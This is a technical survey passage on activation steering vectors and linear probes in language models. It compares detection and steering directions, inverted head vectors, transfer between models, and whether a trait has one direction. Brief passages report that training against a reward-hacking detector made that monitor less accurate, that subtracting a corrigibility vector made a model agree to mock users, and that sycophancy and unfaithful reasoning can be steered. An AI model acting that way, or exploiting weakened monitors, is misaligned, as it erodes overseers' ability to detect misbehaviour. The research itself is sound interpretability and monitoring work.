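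In a second example, the two conditions differ on average only in the first channel, yet the best filter gives the second channel twice as much weight. The random variation in the two channels is related, so the second channel helps to cancel noise in the first. Using both raises the correlation with the correct label from 0.83 to 0.92. Haufe and colleagues also show how to convert a filter $w$ into its pattern $a$, using the covariance matrix of the data, $\Sigma_x$:

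$$a \propto \Sigma_x\, w .$$

In this example the formula gives $(1, 0)$, which correctly leaves out the second channel.

The mean difference is a pattern because it is the change in average activation from texts without the trait to texts with it. A trained probe is a filter. A sparse autoencoder learns both a filter and a pattern for each feature. The filter computes how active the feature is, and the pattern is the feature's direction in the dictionary.

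### From the best detector to the mean difference

The *Fisher discriminant* is the filter that best separates two sets of activations, in the following sense. Write $\Delta\mu$ for the mean difference and $\Sigma$ for the average covariance within the two sets, which describes how widely the texts in each set vary in every direction. Along a direction $w$, the separation between the sets in standard deviations (the index $d'$ that Braun and colleagues used) is

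$$\frac{|w^\top \Delta\mu|}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}} .$$

The discriminant $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$ maximizes the gap between the means of texts with and without the trait, relative to the spread within each group. It starts from the mean difference $\Delta\mu$ and gives less weight to directions in which texts of the same kind vary a lot.

For a two-dimensional example, let $\Delta\mu = (1, 1)$, so the trait raises both numbers equally, and let the numbers vary independently within each set, with variances of 1 and 9. The discriminant is $(1, 1/9)$, which lies 38.7 degrees from the mean difference. It gives the second number one-ninth the weight of the first because the second has nine times the variance. The separation is $2/\sqrt{10} = 0.63$ standard deviations along the mean difference and 1.05 along the discriminant. If both sets are normally distributed, a randomly chosen text with the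 trait scores higher than one without it 67% of the time along the mean difference and 77% of the time along the discriminant.

Used as an edit, the discriminant moves the first number nine times as far as the second, although the trait moves them equally. The edit is 38.7 degrees from the mean difference, so only 78% of its length (the cosine of that angle) lies along the mean difference.

Adding a multiple of the identity matrix $I$ to the covariance gives a family of directions between the two:

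$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu .$$

When $\lambda = 0$, this is the Fisher discriminant. As $\lambda$ grows, the differences in variance matter less and the direction approaches the mean difference. Here is this family of directions in the two-dimensional example.

| $\lambda$ | Direction | Angle from the mean difference | Separation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
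| 0 | (1, 0.11) | 38.7° | 1.05 |
| 1 | (1, 0.20) | 33.7° | 1.03 |
| 5 | (1, 0.43) | 21.8° | 0.88 |
| 50 | (1, 0.86) | 4.2° | 0.67 |
| No limit | (1, 1) | 0° | 0.63 |

If activations varied equally in all directions, every member of the family would point the same way and the choice of $\lambda$ wouldn't matter.

### One family, two tests

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) measured detection and steering along this whole family, whereas earlier comparisons had mostly set one trained probe against the mean difference. The paper tested truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. The truthfulness data were true and false answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and the sentiment data were 2,000 positive and negative Yelp reviews.

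They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5. For truthfulness, they measured steering by how much the edit raised the log-probability of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, they measured how much the edit favoured positive words over negative ones as the continuation of a review.

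A direction can seem to steer well only because it disturbs the model more. To prevent this, Sadeghi and Becker compared all directions at the same side effect, which they measured on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences. With $p_0$ as the model's probabilities for the next word before the edit, $p_T$ as its probabilities afterwards and $N$ as the set of neutral sentences, the side effect is

$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_T(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

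The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is 0 when the edit leaves the model's predictions unchanged, and it grows as the edited and unedited predictions differ more. Sadeghi and Becker adjusted the strength of each direction until the KL divergence reached a small fixed value.

They expressed $\lambda$ in multiples of $\tau$, the average variance per dimension within the two sets. In the two-dimensional example, $\tau$ is 5. In all six combinations of model and concept, detection was best near $\lambda = \tau$, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. At the mean difference, the AUROC fell to 0.60 to 0.89. Steering was strongest much closer to the mean difference, with $\lambda$ between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$.

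Gemma had the widest gap between detection and steering. Its mean-difference direction for truthfulness had an AUROC of only 0.596, little better than guessing, but steering along that direction raised the true answer's margin by 0.56, almost as much as in Qwen and more than in Llama.

Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the tests at ten layers in each model. The best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference than the best detectors did in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference didn't steer at all. In four of the 59, the range of near-best steering directions overlapped with the range of near-best detectors. The best steering and detection directions also differed when they rotated activations towards a direction instead of adding it, in the four cases where rotation could reach the fixed side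 effect.

The layer tests also show that detection accuracy is a poor guide to how well steering works. Llama's best truthfulness detector was almost as accurate at layer 28 (AUROC 0.937) as at layer 10 (0.946). But steering with the mean difference raised the true answer's margin by only 0.011 at layer 28, compared with 0.455 at layer 10, even though a larger side effect was allowed at layer 28.

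A simple rule explains much of the pattern. If only the part of the push that lies along the mean difference affects behaviour, then

$$\frac{\text{effect of } w_\lambda}{\text{effect of } \Delta\mu} \approx \frac{\alpha_\lambda}{\alpha_{\Delta\mu}}\,\cos(w_\lambda, \Delta\mu),$$

where each $\alpha$ is the strength at which that direction reaches the fixed side effect. At the detector end of the family, the cosine was between 0.25 and 0.46, and the directions could push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard as the mean difference before reaching the limit. The rule predicted where steering would be strongest in all six combinations. It underestimated some effects, especially in Gemma, so other parts of the push must matter too.

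### Where steering works best

The position of the best steering direction is much less certain than the split. In the main tests, Sadeghi and Becker built the directions from one kind of text and steered on another. For example, the sentiment detector used up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained 24 words of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was". They repeated the tests with matched texts.

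The table gives steering effects relative to the mean difference, so 1.00 means as strong as the mean difference. For the "best" direction, Sadeghi and Becker chose the $\lambda$ with the strongest effect on one half of the test data and measured its effect on the other half.

| Concept and model | At $\lambda = \tau$, original texts | At $\lambda = \tau$, matched texts | Best $\lambda$, original texts | Best $\lambda$, matched texts |
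|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

With the original texts, a direction near the best sentiment detector steered nearly as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% better. With matched texts, the detector lost much of its effect, and an intermediate direction kept its advantage only in Qwen. The ratios for truthfulness in Gemma are large because removing an instruction from the prompt cut the effect of the mean difference from 0.56 to 0.19, which made the other directions look strong by comparison.

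The layer also matters. For sentiment, an intermediate direction beat the mean difference by a clear margin at 29 of the 30 combinations of model and layer, but for truthfulness it did so at only 9. The layer tests used the original texts, so the mismatch may partly explain the 29 successes. A value of $\lambda$ that works well for one layer or prompt format may not work for another.

These results cover three models and single directions. The steering scores measure changes in probability, which may be too small to change the model's answer. Sadeghi and Becker also built and tested the truthfulness directions on different questions from the same benchmark.

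### Moving a direction to another model

Detectors and edits also need different treatment when a developer moves them between models. Suppose a linear map $M_{A\to B}$ predicts model B's activations from model A's, and another map $M_{B\to A}$ predicts in the opposite direction. A steering vector is a change in A's activations, so the first map turns it into a change in B's. A detector computes a score from A's activations. To use it in B, the developer has to convert B's activations into A's and then compute the score. This gives two rules:

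$$v_B = M_{A\to B}\, v_A, \qquad w_B = M_{B\to A}^\top\, w_A .$$

Sadeghi and Becker fitted the maps on neutral text and used them to move the directions between all three models. A transferred detector kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the receiving model's own detector. A transferred mean difference kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect, which was a smaller share than the matching detector kept in 11 of 12 cases.

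The comparison is rough, because a real loss may barely lower an AUROC that is near its ceiling. On a scale without this problem, detectors did better in 9 of the 12 cases. The maps also predicted activations less well on the concept texts than on neutral text, which may account for some of the lost steering. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the thresholds that Sadeghi and Becker set in advance.

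The choice of rule made a clearer difference. When moved into Llama and Qwen with the rule for steering vectors, Gemma's mean difference had 62% to 81% of the effect of those models' own vectors. It had almost no effect when moved with the rule for detectors.

### Vectors that work backwards

In Sadeghi and Becker's tests, the usual problem with a detector was weak steering. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found detectors that steer the wrong way. They computed a mean difference from the outputs of each *attention head*, one of the separate units that make up the attention part of each layer.

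They call a vector *inverted* if it meets three conditions. It must detect the concept well, with texts that show the concept scoring higher. Adding it must reduce the concept, with the effect growing fairly steadily as the strength rises. And the effect must be large. If $S(\alpha)$ is the average concept score at strength $\alpha$, the size of the inverted effect is

$$\max_{\alpha \le 0} S(\alpha) - \min_{\alpha \ge 0} S(\alpha),$$

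counting only strengths that leave the model's output intact. A *regular* vector is an equally good detector that increases the concept when added.

Torop and colleagues searched Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B for both inverted and regular vectors. The five concepts were truthfulness, refusal, wealth-seeking, myopia (a preference for short-term rewards) and corrigibility, which here means accepting changes that would make the model less helpful, harmless or honest. They steered each accurate head separately on multiple-choice questions. For each of the 15 combinations of model and concept, they kept the three strongest vectors of each kind, which gave 45 inverted and 45 regular vectors. One inverted vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen had an AUROC of 0.97, yet the wealth-seeking score fell steadily as they added more of the vector.

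The effect also appeared in free writing. Torop and colleagues asked Qwen whether it would agree to poke fun at people who ask basic arithmetic questions, and it declined. After they *subtracted* a vector that detects corrigibility, it agreed.

Tan and colleagues had already found inputs on which steering backfires, but their vectors usually worked on average. Inverted vectors backfire on average, so changing their sign can correct them. Torop and colleagues deliberately picked the strongest cases, so the 45 vectors show that inversion occurs across these models and concepts, but not how common it is.

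The possibility of inversion is less strange than it sounds. As with Kim and colleagues' sensitivity measure for image classifiers, a small push along $v$ changes a behaviour score by approximately

$$\Delta S \approx \alpha\, g^\top v,$$

where $g$ is the score's gradient. The example texts determine $v$, while the rest of the model determines $g$. Nothing forces the two to agree. If $v = (1, 1)$ and $g = (1, -2)$, adding the vector lowers the score by $\alpha$, however well $v$ separates the texts.

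Torop and colleagues also found a sign of inversion that appears before the model writes anything. They steered one head and observed later heads that detect the same concept. Let $a_0(q)$ and $a_\alpha(q)$ be a later head's output for question $q$ before and after the edit, and let $v'$ be that head's own vector. The response is

$$\kappa_\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{mean}_q\big[(a_\alpha(q) - a_0(q))^\top v'\big]}{\mathrm{sd}_q\big[a_0(q)^\top v'\big]} .$$

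The measure is how far the edit moves a later head's reading of the concept, relative to that reading's normal variation. Strengthening a regular vector raises the later readings, as if the concept were more present. Strengthening an inverted vector lowers them, even though it raises the reading in the head where it acts.

Torop and colleagues calculated how quickly the response changed with strength and averaged the result over the later heads. A negative average indicates an inverted vector. This test classified 81% of the 90 vectors correctly and had an AUROC of 0.91. Among the 36 vectors with the strongest and steadiest effects, the AUROC was 0.99. The researchers treat the falling readings as a symptom of inversion, not an explanation of it.

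The test takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write answers and no judge has to score them. Torop and colleagues used it to improve *inference-time intervention*, a steering method that selects the heads that best detect a concept and pushes them all in the same nominal direction. Any inverted heads among them counteract the others. The researchers reversed the sign of every head with a negative average and compared the result with the original method, both for increasing and for reducing each concept. The correction improved results in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%. The three exceptions were all in Qwen.

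Truthfulness in Gemma illustrates the problem. The unsteered model scored 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. Steering it towards truthfulness with the original method left the score at 0.71, and steering it away raised the score to 0.75. With the corrected signs, steering towards truthfulness raised the score to 0.82, and steering away lowered it to 0.65.

These results show that a developer has to test the sign of an edit, even when the direction's detection score is nearly perfect. They don't show that persona vectors are often inverted, because they concern individual attention heads, whereas a persona vector usually acts on the whole residual stream.

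### Reading the setting instead of the trait

A detector can also respond to the request for a trait rather than the trait itself. Suppose a developer trains a model to take its personality from numbers in the system prompt, so that "neuroticism 0.9" should produce anxious answers and "neuroticism 0.1" calm ones. A feature that represents the digits will correlate with the setting better than almost any other feature, so a developer searching for the one that controls neuroticism would probably find the digit feature first.

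But the feature may only record a number. To produce anxious writing, other parts of the model have to turn that number into worry, rumination and pessimism. Strengthening the number feature might not affect those parts, especially if the edit comes after the model has read the prompt. Entirely different features could drive the behaviour, and they could correlate poorly with the setting if the model's writing doesn't always match it.

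A developer can check what a direction detects by looking at replies that don't match the trait setting in the prompt. If the model writes a calm reply under "neuroticism 0.9", a detector of the number will still give a high score, but a detector of anxious writing won't. The developer can then steer with each direction and see which one changes the replies. The same check applies to ordinary persona vectors, because a direction read at the end of a prompt may detect the instruction to flatter, whether or not the model then flatters anyone.

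### Separate tests for edits and monitors

High detection accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that a direction will work as an edit. Successful steering doesn't guarantee accurate detection either, which matters just as much for developers who reuse a steering vector as a monitor. Gemma's mean difference for truthfulness would make a poor lie detector, since it ranks a true answer above a false one only about 60% of the time.

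The choice of which tokens to score can also weaken a monitor. Sadeghi and Becker built their directions from the last token of each text. When they used a direction to score every token and kept the highest score, as some monitors do, the AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.10. Developers should test the version of a monitor that they will run.

Changing a model's behaviour can also make a monitor less accurate. Fel and colleagues trained models to stop *reward hacking* (earning a high score in training without doing the intended task), using an internal detector of the behaviour as part of the training signal. In versions where training could also alter the activations that the detector read, the hacking stopped, but the original detector became much less accurate. A new linear detector fitted to the trained model restored monitoring. The study used training rather than steering, but it is a good reason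 to recheck a monitor after any change to the model.

The simplest solution is to build two directions from the same examples. The mean difference is a sensible starting point for the edit, and a discriminant with a moderate $\lambda$ is a sensible one for the monitor. Both have closed-form formulas, so the second adds little work. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) also uses separate directions for detection and intervention in its study of models that invent facts, such as the capital of "Norlandia". Its intervention direction promotes the wording of refusals.

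### When one vector is good enough

Separate directions for detecting and producing a trait may be unnecessary in practice, because mean differences often do both tolerably well. In Sadeghi and Becker's tests, they were much better detectors in other models than in Gemma, with an AUROC of up to 0.89. Braun and colleagues also found that clear separation is linked to reliable steering, which supports using one vector. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, clear separation means that an activation's position along the mean difference represents the state of the behaviour, so pushing the activation along that line is more likely to change what the model does.

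Fel and colleagues used a mean difference, read from a frozen copy of the original model, to reward a model for being less harmful during training. The trained model was less harmful than equally useful models trained with detectors they kept updating. It was also easier to monitor afterwards.

For some concepts, the detector also steers well. Sadeghi and Becker tested a direction for "unknown", meant to make a model admit that it doesn't know an answer. In Qwen and Gemma, the detector increased such admissions about as much as the mean difference did. On wrong answers that the model gave inconsistently, the detector increased them by 28 percentage points in Qwen and the mean difference by 30, while both increased them by 18 points in Gemma. In Llama, the detector was weaker, at 32 points against 44.

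A compromise direction within the family may also work well enough for both detection and steering. For truthfulness in Llama, the direction at $10\tau$ had an AUROC of about 0.95, compared with 0.96 for the best detector. It kept 74% of the mean difference's steering effect, while the best detector kept 21%. A developer who wants a single vector could reasonably start with this direction, provided they measure detection and steering separately on the model, layer and kind of text they plan to use.

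## Does a trait have one direction or many?

Two vectors built for the same purpose can also point in different directions. A developer might extract a politeness vector in two ways and find that the two vectors differ greatly but make the model about equally polite. Calling either one "the politeness direction" would then be arbitrary.

People who say that a trait has many directions can mean three things. They may mean that different vectors have the same effect, in which case successful steering doesn't reveal what a vector represents. They may mean that the model produces the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms, in which case blocking one may leave the behaviour intact. Or they may mean that one word names several behaviours, in which case the developer still has to decide which of them to steer.

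### Components that never reach the output

Venkatesh and Kurapath make a general argument for interchangeable vectors in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. It starts from the *Jacobian* $J(x)$, a matrix that records how fast each output changes as each number in the activation changes. The outputs are the scores that the model gives to every word in its vocabulary before choosing the next one. The matrix has one row for each of these scores and one column for each of the activation's $d$ numbers. If $o(x)$ is the list of scores for prompt $x$, a small push along $v$ gives

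$$o_{\text{steered}}(x) \approx o(x) + \alpha\, J(x)\,v .$$

The push affects the scores only through $Jv$. If some direction $v_0$ satisfies $Jv_0 = 0$, then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv ,$$

so adding $v_0$ to the vector changes nothing that anyone can observe. Such directions make up the *null space* of $J$, which has $d - \mathrm{rank}(J)$ dimensions. If it contains even one direction, infinitely many vectors have the same effect as $v$.

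Suppose an activation holds three numbers and the scores depend only on the first two. Adding (2, 1, 0) then has the same effect on the scores as adding (2, 1, 50), although the angle between the two vectors is 87 degrees. Venkatesh and Kurapath accept that steering works, but conclude that its success can't show that a direction represents a concept.

### Tests on five traits

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They computed a mean difference for each of five traits from 50 pairs of prompts and scored the steered outputs with existing text classifiers. To compare two vectors, they divided the difference between the average scores by the scores' standard deviation (Cohen's $d$) and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible.

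In one test, they added a random perpendicular direction to the vector. Over ten such directions, the difference from the original vector averaged 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. With 50 directions, the averages for individual traits ranged from 0.08 to 0.29, exceeding 0.2 for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama.

Another test compared the mean difference with the first principal component, the direction along which the activations varied most.

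| Trait | Cosine, Llama | Difference in effect ($d$), Llama | Cosine, Qwen | Difference in effect ($d$), Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | −0.33 | −0.07 | 0.24 | −0.02 |
| Formality | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Politeness | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Sentiment | −0.54 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Truthfulness | 0.08 | −0.11 | −0.32 | −0.10 |

Llama's two sentiment vectors point in partly opposite directions (a cosine of −0.54), but their effects differ by only 0.19.

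### How much is really invisible?

The algebra is correct, but it depends on a nontrivial null space, and the Jacobian may not have one. The Jacobian has far more rows than columns (roughly 50,000 rows by Venkatesh and Kurapath's figure, against 4,096 columns in Llama), so its rank can be as high as $d$, which would leave no direction invisible.

Venkatesh and Kurapath recorded activations on 200 prompts, counted the directions in which these varied noticeably, and treated all the other directions as the null space. They didn't measure the Jacobian's rank. They counted about 60 directions in Llama and 116 to 139 in Qwen, depending on the layer. But if each prompt contributes one activation, the activations can vary in at most 199 directions, so the method would assign at least 95% of Llama's dimensions to the null space regardless of how the model uses them.

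How much activations vary along a direction is also different from how much the output depends on it. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that directions with a strong average effect on the final layer can account for arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variation in activations. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't verified the link between variation and effect on the output.

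Direct measurements support a weaker version of the argument. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed exact Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B and two other models. In a typical Llama layer, the largest response to a push in any direction was between a hundred and a million times the smallest. This ratio is finite, so a typical layer doesn't erase any direction completely. Together, though, the layers concentrate a push into very few directions. The effective number of directions that influence the final activation falls from about 436 for a push at the last layer to 6.7 for a push at the first. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports a similar pattern for pushes at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over contexts. Many directions therefore have little effect on the final activation, but a large enough push along one of them would still change it noticeably.

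The Jacobian also changes with the prompt, so a component that has no effect when the user asks for a recipe may have one when the user asks for feedback on a poem. To have no effect on any prompt, it has to lie in the null space for every prompt. If each prompt's Jacobian had rank 57 and different prompts involved unrelated directions, 72 prompts would be enough to leave no shared null space in Llama's 4,096 dimensions. Venkatesh and Kurapath recognise this and assume instead that all prompts involve the same few directions. Ostrow and colleagues found that Jacobians in four open models varied between prompts, and that the average could look unlike the Jacobian for any single prompt. But they compared the sizes of the responses, which doesn't show whether the null spaces overlap.

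Finally, the equation holds only for small pushes. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) describes plateaus where small changes to an activation barely affect later layers. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found that steering moves activations from one stable region, or basin, to another. A direction that seems to have little effect within a region could change the output once the push is strong enough to move the activation out of it.

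### Equal effects, or no effects?

Two vectors can produce similar scores because neither has much effect. Suppose a classifier scores the unsteered model 0.50 for positive sentiment and the two steered versions 0.51 and 0.52. If the steered versions scored 0.80 and 0.81 instead, the same small gap would be better evidence that the vectors have equivalent effects.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's effect sizes compare one steered model with another. For the trait scores, the unsteered model appears only as the zero point in their plots of score against steering strength. Each effect size needs a second one alongside it that compares the steered model with the unsteered model.

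The signs of the principal components are arbitrary, which is a further reason for caution. If $v$ is the direction of greatest variation, so is $-v$, and reversing the Llama sentiment component would change the cosine from −0.54 to +0.54. If all ten components steered strongly and their signs were random, the chance that every one shifted its trait in the intended direction would be 1 in 1,024. Unless the researchers chose the signs by their effects, weak steering is a more likely explanation for at least some of the matches.

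Adding a random direction to a working vector is also an easy test to pass, because the sum still contains the working vector. In the main test the added directions had length 1, so if the original vector had length 5, its cosine similarity with the sum would be 0.98. Even when the lengths match, the test shows only that adding random directions doesn't disrupt the trait, not that a different direction could produce it.

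Adding a random vector to a model's activations often doesn't change the kind of text it writes. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), a random vector changed GPT-2-XL's word probabilities more than an anger vector did, but didn't change the kind of text it wrote. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) found that, from layer 3 onwards, outputs were more sensitive to differences between real activations than to random directions. The difference between two randomly paired activations is therefore a harder control than a random vector. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* uses this control because it matches a contrastive vector in everything except meaning.

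Another of Venkatesh and Kurapath's tests shows that the added directions did change the model's output. They measured how far the scores for all possible next words moved when they added a perpendicular direction as long as the steering vector $v$. In Qwen, the scores moved 85% to 105% as far as they had with $v$. The researchers stress that this was less than the distance between the results of steering with $v$ and with a random vector of the same length. But two perpendicular vectors of equal length are $\sqrt{2}$ times that length apart, so the ratio of the two distances would be $1/\sqrt{2} = 0.71$ even if every direction mattered equally. Qwen's ratios were 0.67 to 0.73, so the added direction changed the output about as much as any other would. The trait classifiers mostly didn't detect the change.

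### Perpendicular vectors that both work

Different vectors can change a trait's score equally even without a null space, because a small push affects the score only through its component along the score's gradient, $g$. If $g = (1, 0)$, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) raise the score equally although they are perpendicular. They have different effects on anything else that depends on the second coordinate.

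This freedom is limited because the squared cosines of mutually perpendicular directions with $g$ can't add up to more than 1, so at most $1/c^2$ of them can each have a cosine of $c$ with it. Four can have a cosine of 0.5, each needing twice the push that $g$ would need, and a hundred can have a cosine of 0.1, each needing ten times the push. Nearly all of that extra length is perpendicular to $g$, where it may have side effects. For one prompt and a small push, $g$ is still the single most efficient direction.

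The best example comes from Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a planted hint towards a wrong answer, then steered the models to mention the hint in their written reasoning. They built some vectors from mean differences and others by optimisation, adjusting a vector until the model became likely to produce a chosen text. On the MMLU benchmark, vectors from all four of their methods raised the rate at which Gemma-3 12B mentioned the hint by 24 to 28 percentage points over the unsteered model.

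On another benchmark, GPQA, the optimised vectors were almost perpendicular to the mean differences, with cosines between −0.04 and 0.04. But the mean difference raised the rate on GPQA by only 6 points, within the margin of error, so these cosines may not compare two vectors that both work. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) found similarly low cosines, from −0.03 to −0.05, between averaged and predicted vectors for an author's style.

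A low cosine between two traits' vectors is hard to interpret without knowing the cosine between vectors built for the same trait from different examples. The style study leaves that comparison to future work. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* made it for emotions in speech, using separate groups of speakers. Two "angry" vectors had a cosine of 0.65, while "angry" and "surprised" had 0.60. That 0.60 was almost as high as the data allowed, though it would normally suggest a moderate difference. "Sad" was much more distinct, since the cosine between two "sad" vectors was 0.58 higher than the cosine between "sad" and its nearest neighbour.

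A vector perpendicular to an effective one does not always work as well. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train vectors that improve a model's mathematical reasoning. At two layers, they trained a replacement that had to stay perpendicular to the original, and neither replacement performed as well.

### Several mechanisms for one behaviour

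Even vectors that produce similar benchmark gains can work in different ways. Sinii and colleagues trained a separate vector at each layer, and most of the vectors improved accuracy on mathematics. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector mainly made the model begin its answer with "To". Adding that word to the prompt, without steering, recovered about three-quarters of the gain. The vector one layer earlier worked largely through the final layer's MLP and also favoured words about process, for example "calculations" over "solution".

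For character traits, *Gotta Catch them all* offers suggestive evidence from Gemma-2-9B. It instructed the model to be sycophantic out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. The answers were hard to tell apart, and an LLM judge choosing among five conditions was right 57.8% of the time. Probes on the activations separated the three kinds perfectly from layer 14 onwards. The probes could have been detecting the different instructions, but they were still 96.7% accurate when only the situation varied. According to the study, the wording of the situations could explain even that result.

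The study also found that the model didn't depend on the identified directions. Adding eight directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the shift for approval-seeking, 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. Removing them from a sycophantic run had less than 7% of the effect of disabling the layer. A developer could therefore produce a trait by adding a vector but fail to prevent the trait by removing that vector. All three kinds of sycophancy shared a dominant direction, which may be what an ordinary sycophancy vector captures. The study didn't test whether steering could turn one kind into another.

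### One word for several behaviours

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* separates sycophantic agreement (with a user's false claim) from genuine agreement (with a true one) and from exaggerated praise. Its main tests used only questions the model could answer correctly on its own, so that ignorance wouldn't count as sycophancy. The paper then computed a mean difference for each behaviour.

The directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in the early layers of Qwen3-30B, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose again in later layers. The direction for praise had a cosine below 0.2 with both at every layer. A developer may therefore find one direction for agreement or two, depending on the layer they choose.

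Steering gave a similar result. The table shows the average change in the target behaviour across layers, in percentage points, with the largest change in either of the other two behaviours in brackets.

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

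This is good evidence that praise and agreement are separate in these models. The split between the two kinds of agreement is harder to interpret, because they also differ in whether the answer is true. Some of the "sycophantic agreement" direction may represent stating a falsehood, and the study does not settle how that direction relates to honesty.

A single sycophancy vector can still work, because it mixes the separate directions. If half the examples show only agreement and half only praise, and the two shifts are perpendicular and equally long, the mean difference has a cosine of 0.71 with each. Steering against it reduces both behaviours, so a developer can't use it to reduce praise alone. Whether praise and agreement belong to one trait is partly a matter of definition. *Sycophantic Praise* treats praise and subtler forms of validation as expressions of the same tendency to affirm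 users, but accepts that praise and agreement are separable inside a model.

"Faithful reasoning" might also be ambiguous, since admitting to using one kind of hint may differ from admitting to using another. Nguyen and colleagues built a vector for each of four hints on GPQA: a Stanford professor's opinion, a metadata tag, a clue about the grader and an improperly obtained tip. In Gemma-3 12B, three of the vectors had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with each other, and only the grader vector was unlike the others. In the two smaller models, the vectors were not consistently similar. Across benchmarks, Gemma-3 12B's GPQA and MMLU vectors had a cosine of 0.78, but neither resembled its BBH vector.

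These results don't establish that only the larger model has a general direction for faithfulness, because the researchers took each vector from whichever layer best predicted mentions of the hint, and in Gemma-3 4B those layers ranged from 3 to 33. They also built vectors from template answers and compared these at one shared layer.

| Model | Vectors for different hints, each at its own layer | Template vectors at a shared layer (average cosine) | Answers mentioning the hint, before and after steering |
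|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | no consistent agreement | 0.88 | 52% → 51% |
| Qwen-3.5 9B | no consistent agreement | 0.71 | 47% → 48% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.49 to 0.82 for three of four | 0.88 | 47% → 54% |

When compared at the same layer, the template vectors pointed in similar directions in all three models. The templates' shared wording could have produced some of that similarity, so it doesn't prove that the smaller models have a general direction either. Steering did almost nothing in the smaller models, so similarity between vectors doesn't guarantee an effect. A vector can also affect behavior on another dataset without being similar to that dataset's own vector. In Gemma-3 12B, the BBH vector increased mentions of the hint on MMLU even though its cosine with the MMLU vector was only 0.04.

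### Narrowing the choice

Testing varied prompts is the most direct way to tell candidate vectors apart, because a component goes undetected only if it has no visible effect on any of them. A developer can look for prompts on which $J(x)v$ and $J(x)v'$ differ most and compare the steered answers there. Venkatesh and Kurapath tried new topics and genres, and most of the differences stayed small. But even on familiar prompts, the difference between the original and altered vectors reached about 0.7 in Cohen's $d$ for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to noisy classifiers, but Cohen's $d$ divides by the spread of the scores, so extra noise should make it smaller.

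Ostrow and colleagues offer a way to measure whether a direction does the same thing in different contexts. Let $G_c$ be the Jacobian for context $c$, averaged over the later tokens that a push can affect. The *context coherence* of a direction is

$$\rho_c(v) = \frac{\lVert \mathrm{mean}_c\, G_c v \rVert}{\mathrm{mean}_c\, \lVert G_c v \rVert} .$$

Coherence is 1 if a push has the same effect in every context and 0 if the effects cancel. A candidate with low coherence is unlikely to represent one trait that works the same way everywhere. High coherence is weaker evidence that a candidate does represent such a trait, because a direction for long answers could also have high coherence.

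Preferring simple vectors can also reduce the options. Among all vectors with the same $Jv$, only the one with no component in the null space is shortest. In the earlier example, this means choosing (2, 1, 0) over (2, 1, 50). A *sparsity* rule instead selects the vector with the fewest nonzero parts, for instance the fewest features from a sparse autoencoder. The two rules can select different vectors. If the output depends only on the sum of two numbers, the shortest vector that raises it by 1 is (0.5, 0.5), while the sparsest are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are tied. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest sparsity but haven't tested it. Either rule makes the choice reproducible, but the chosen vector still needs convergent evidence before it can be named after the trait.

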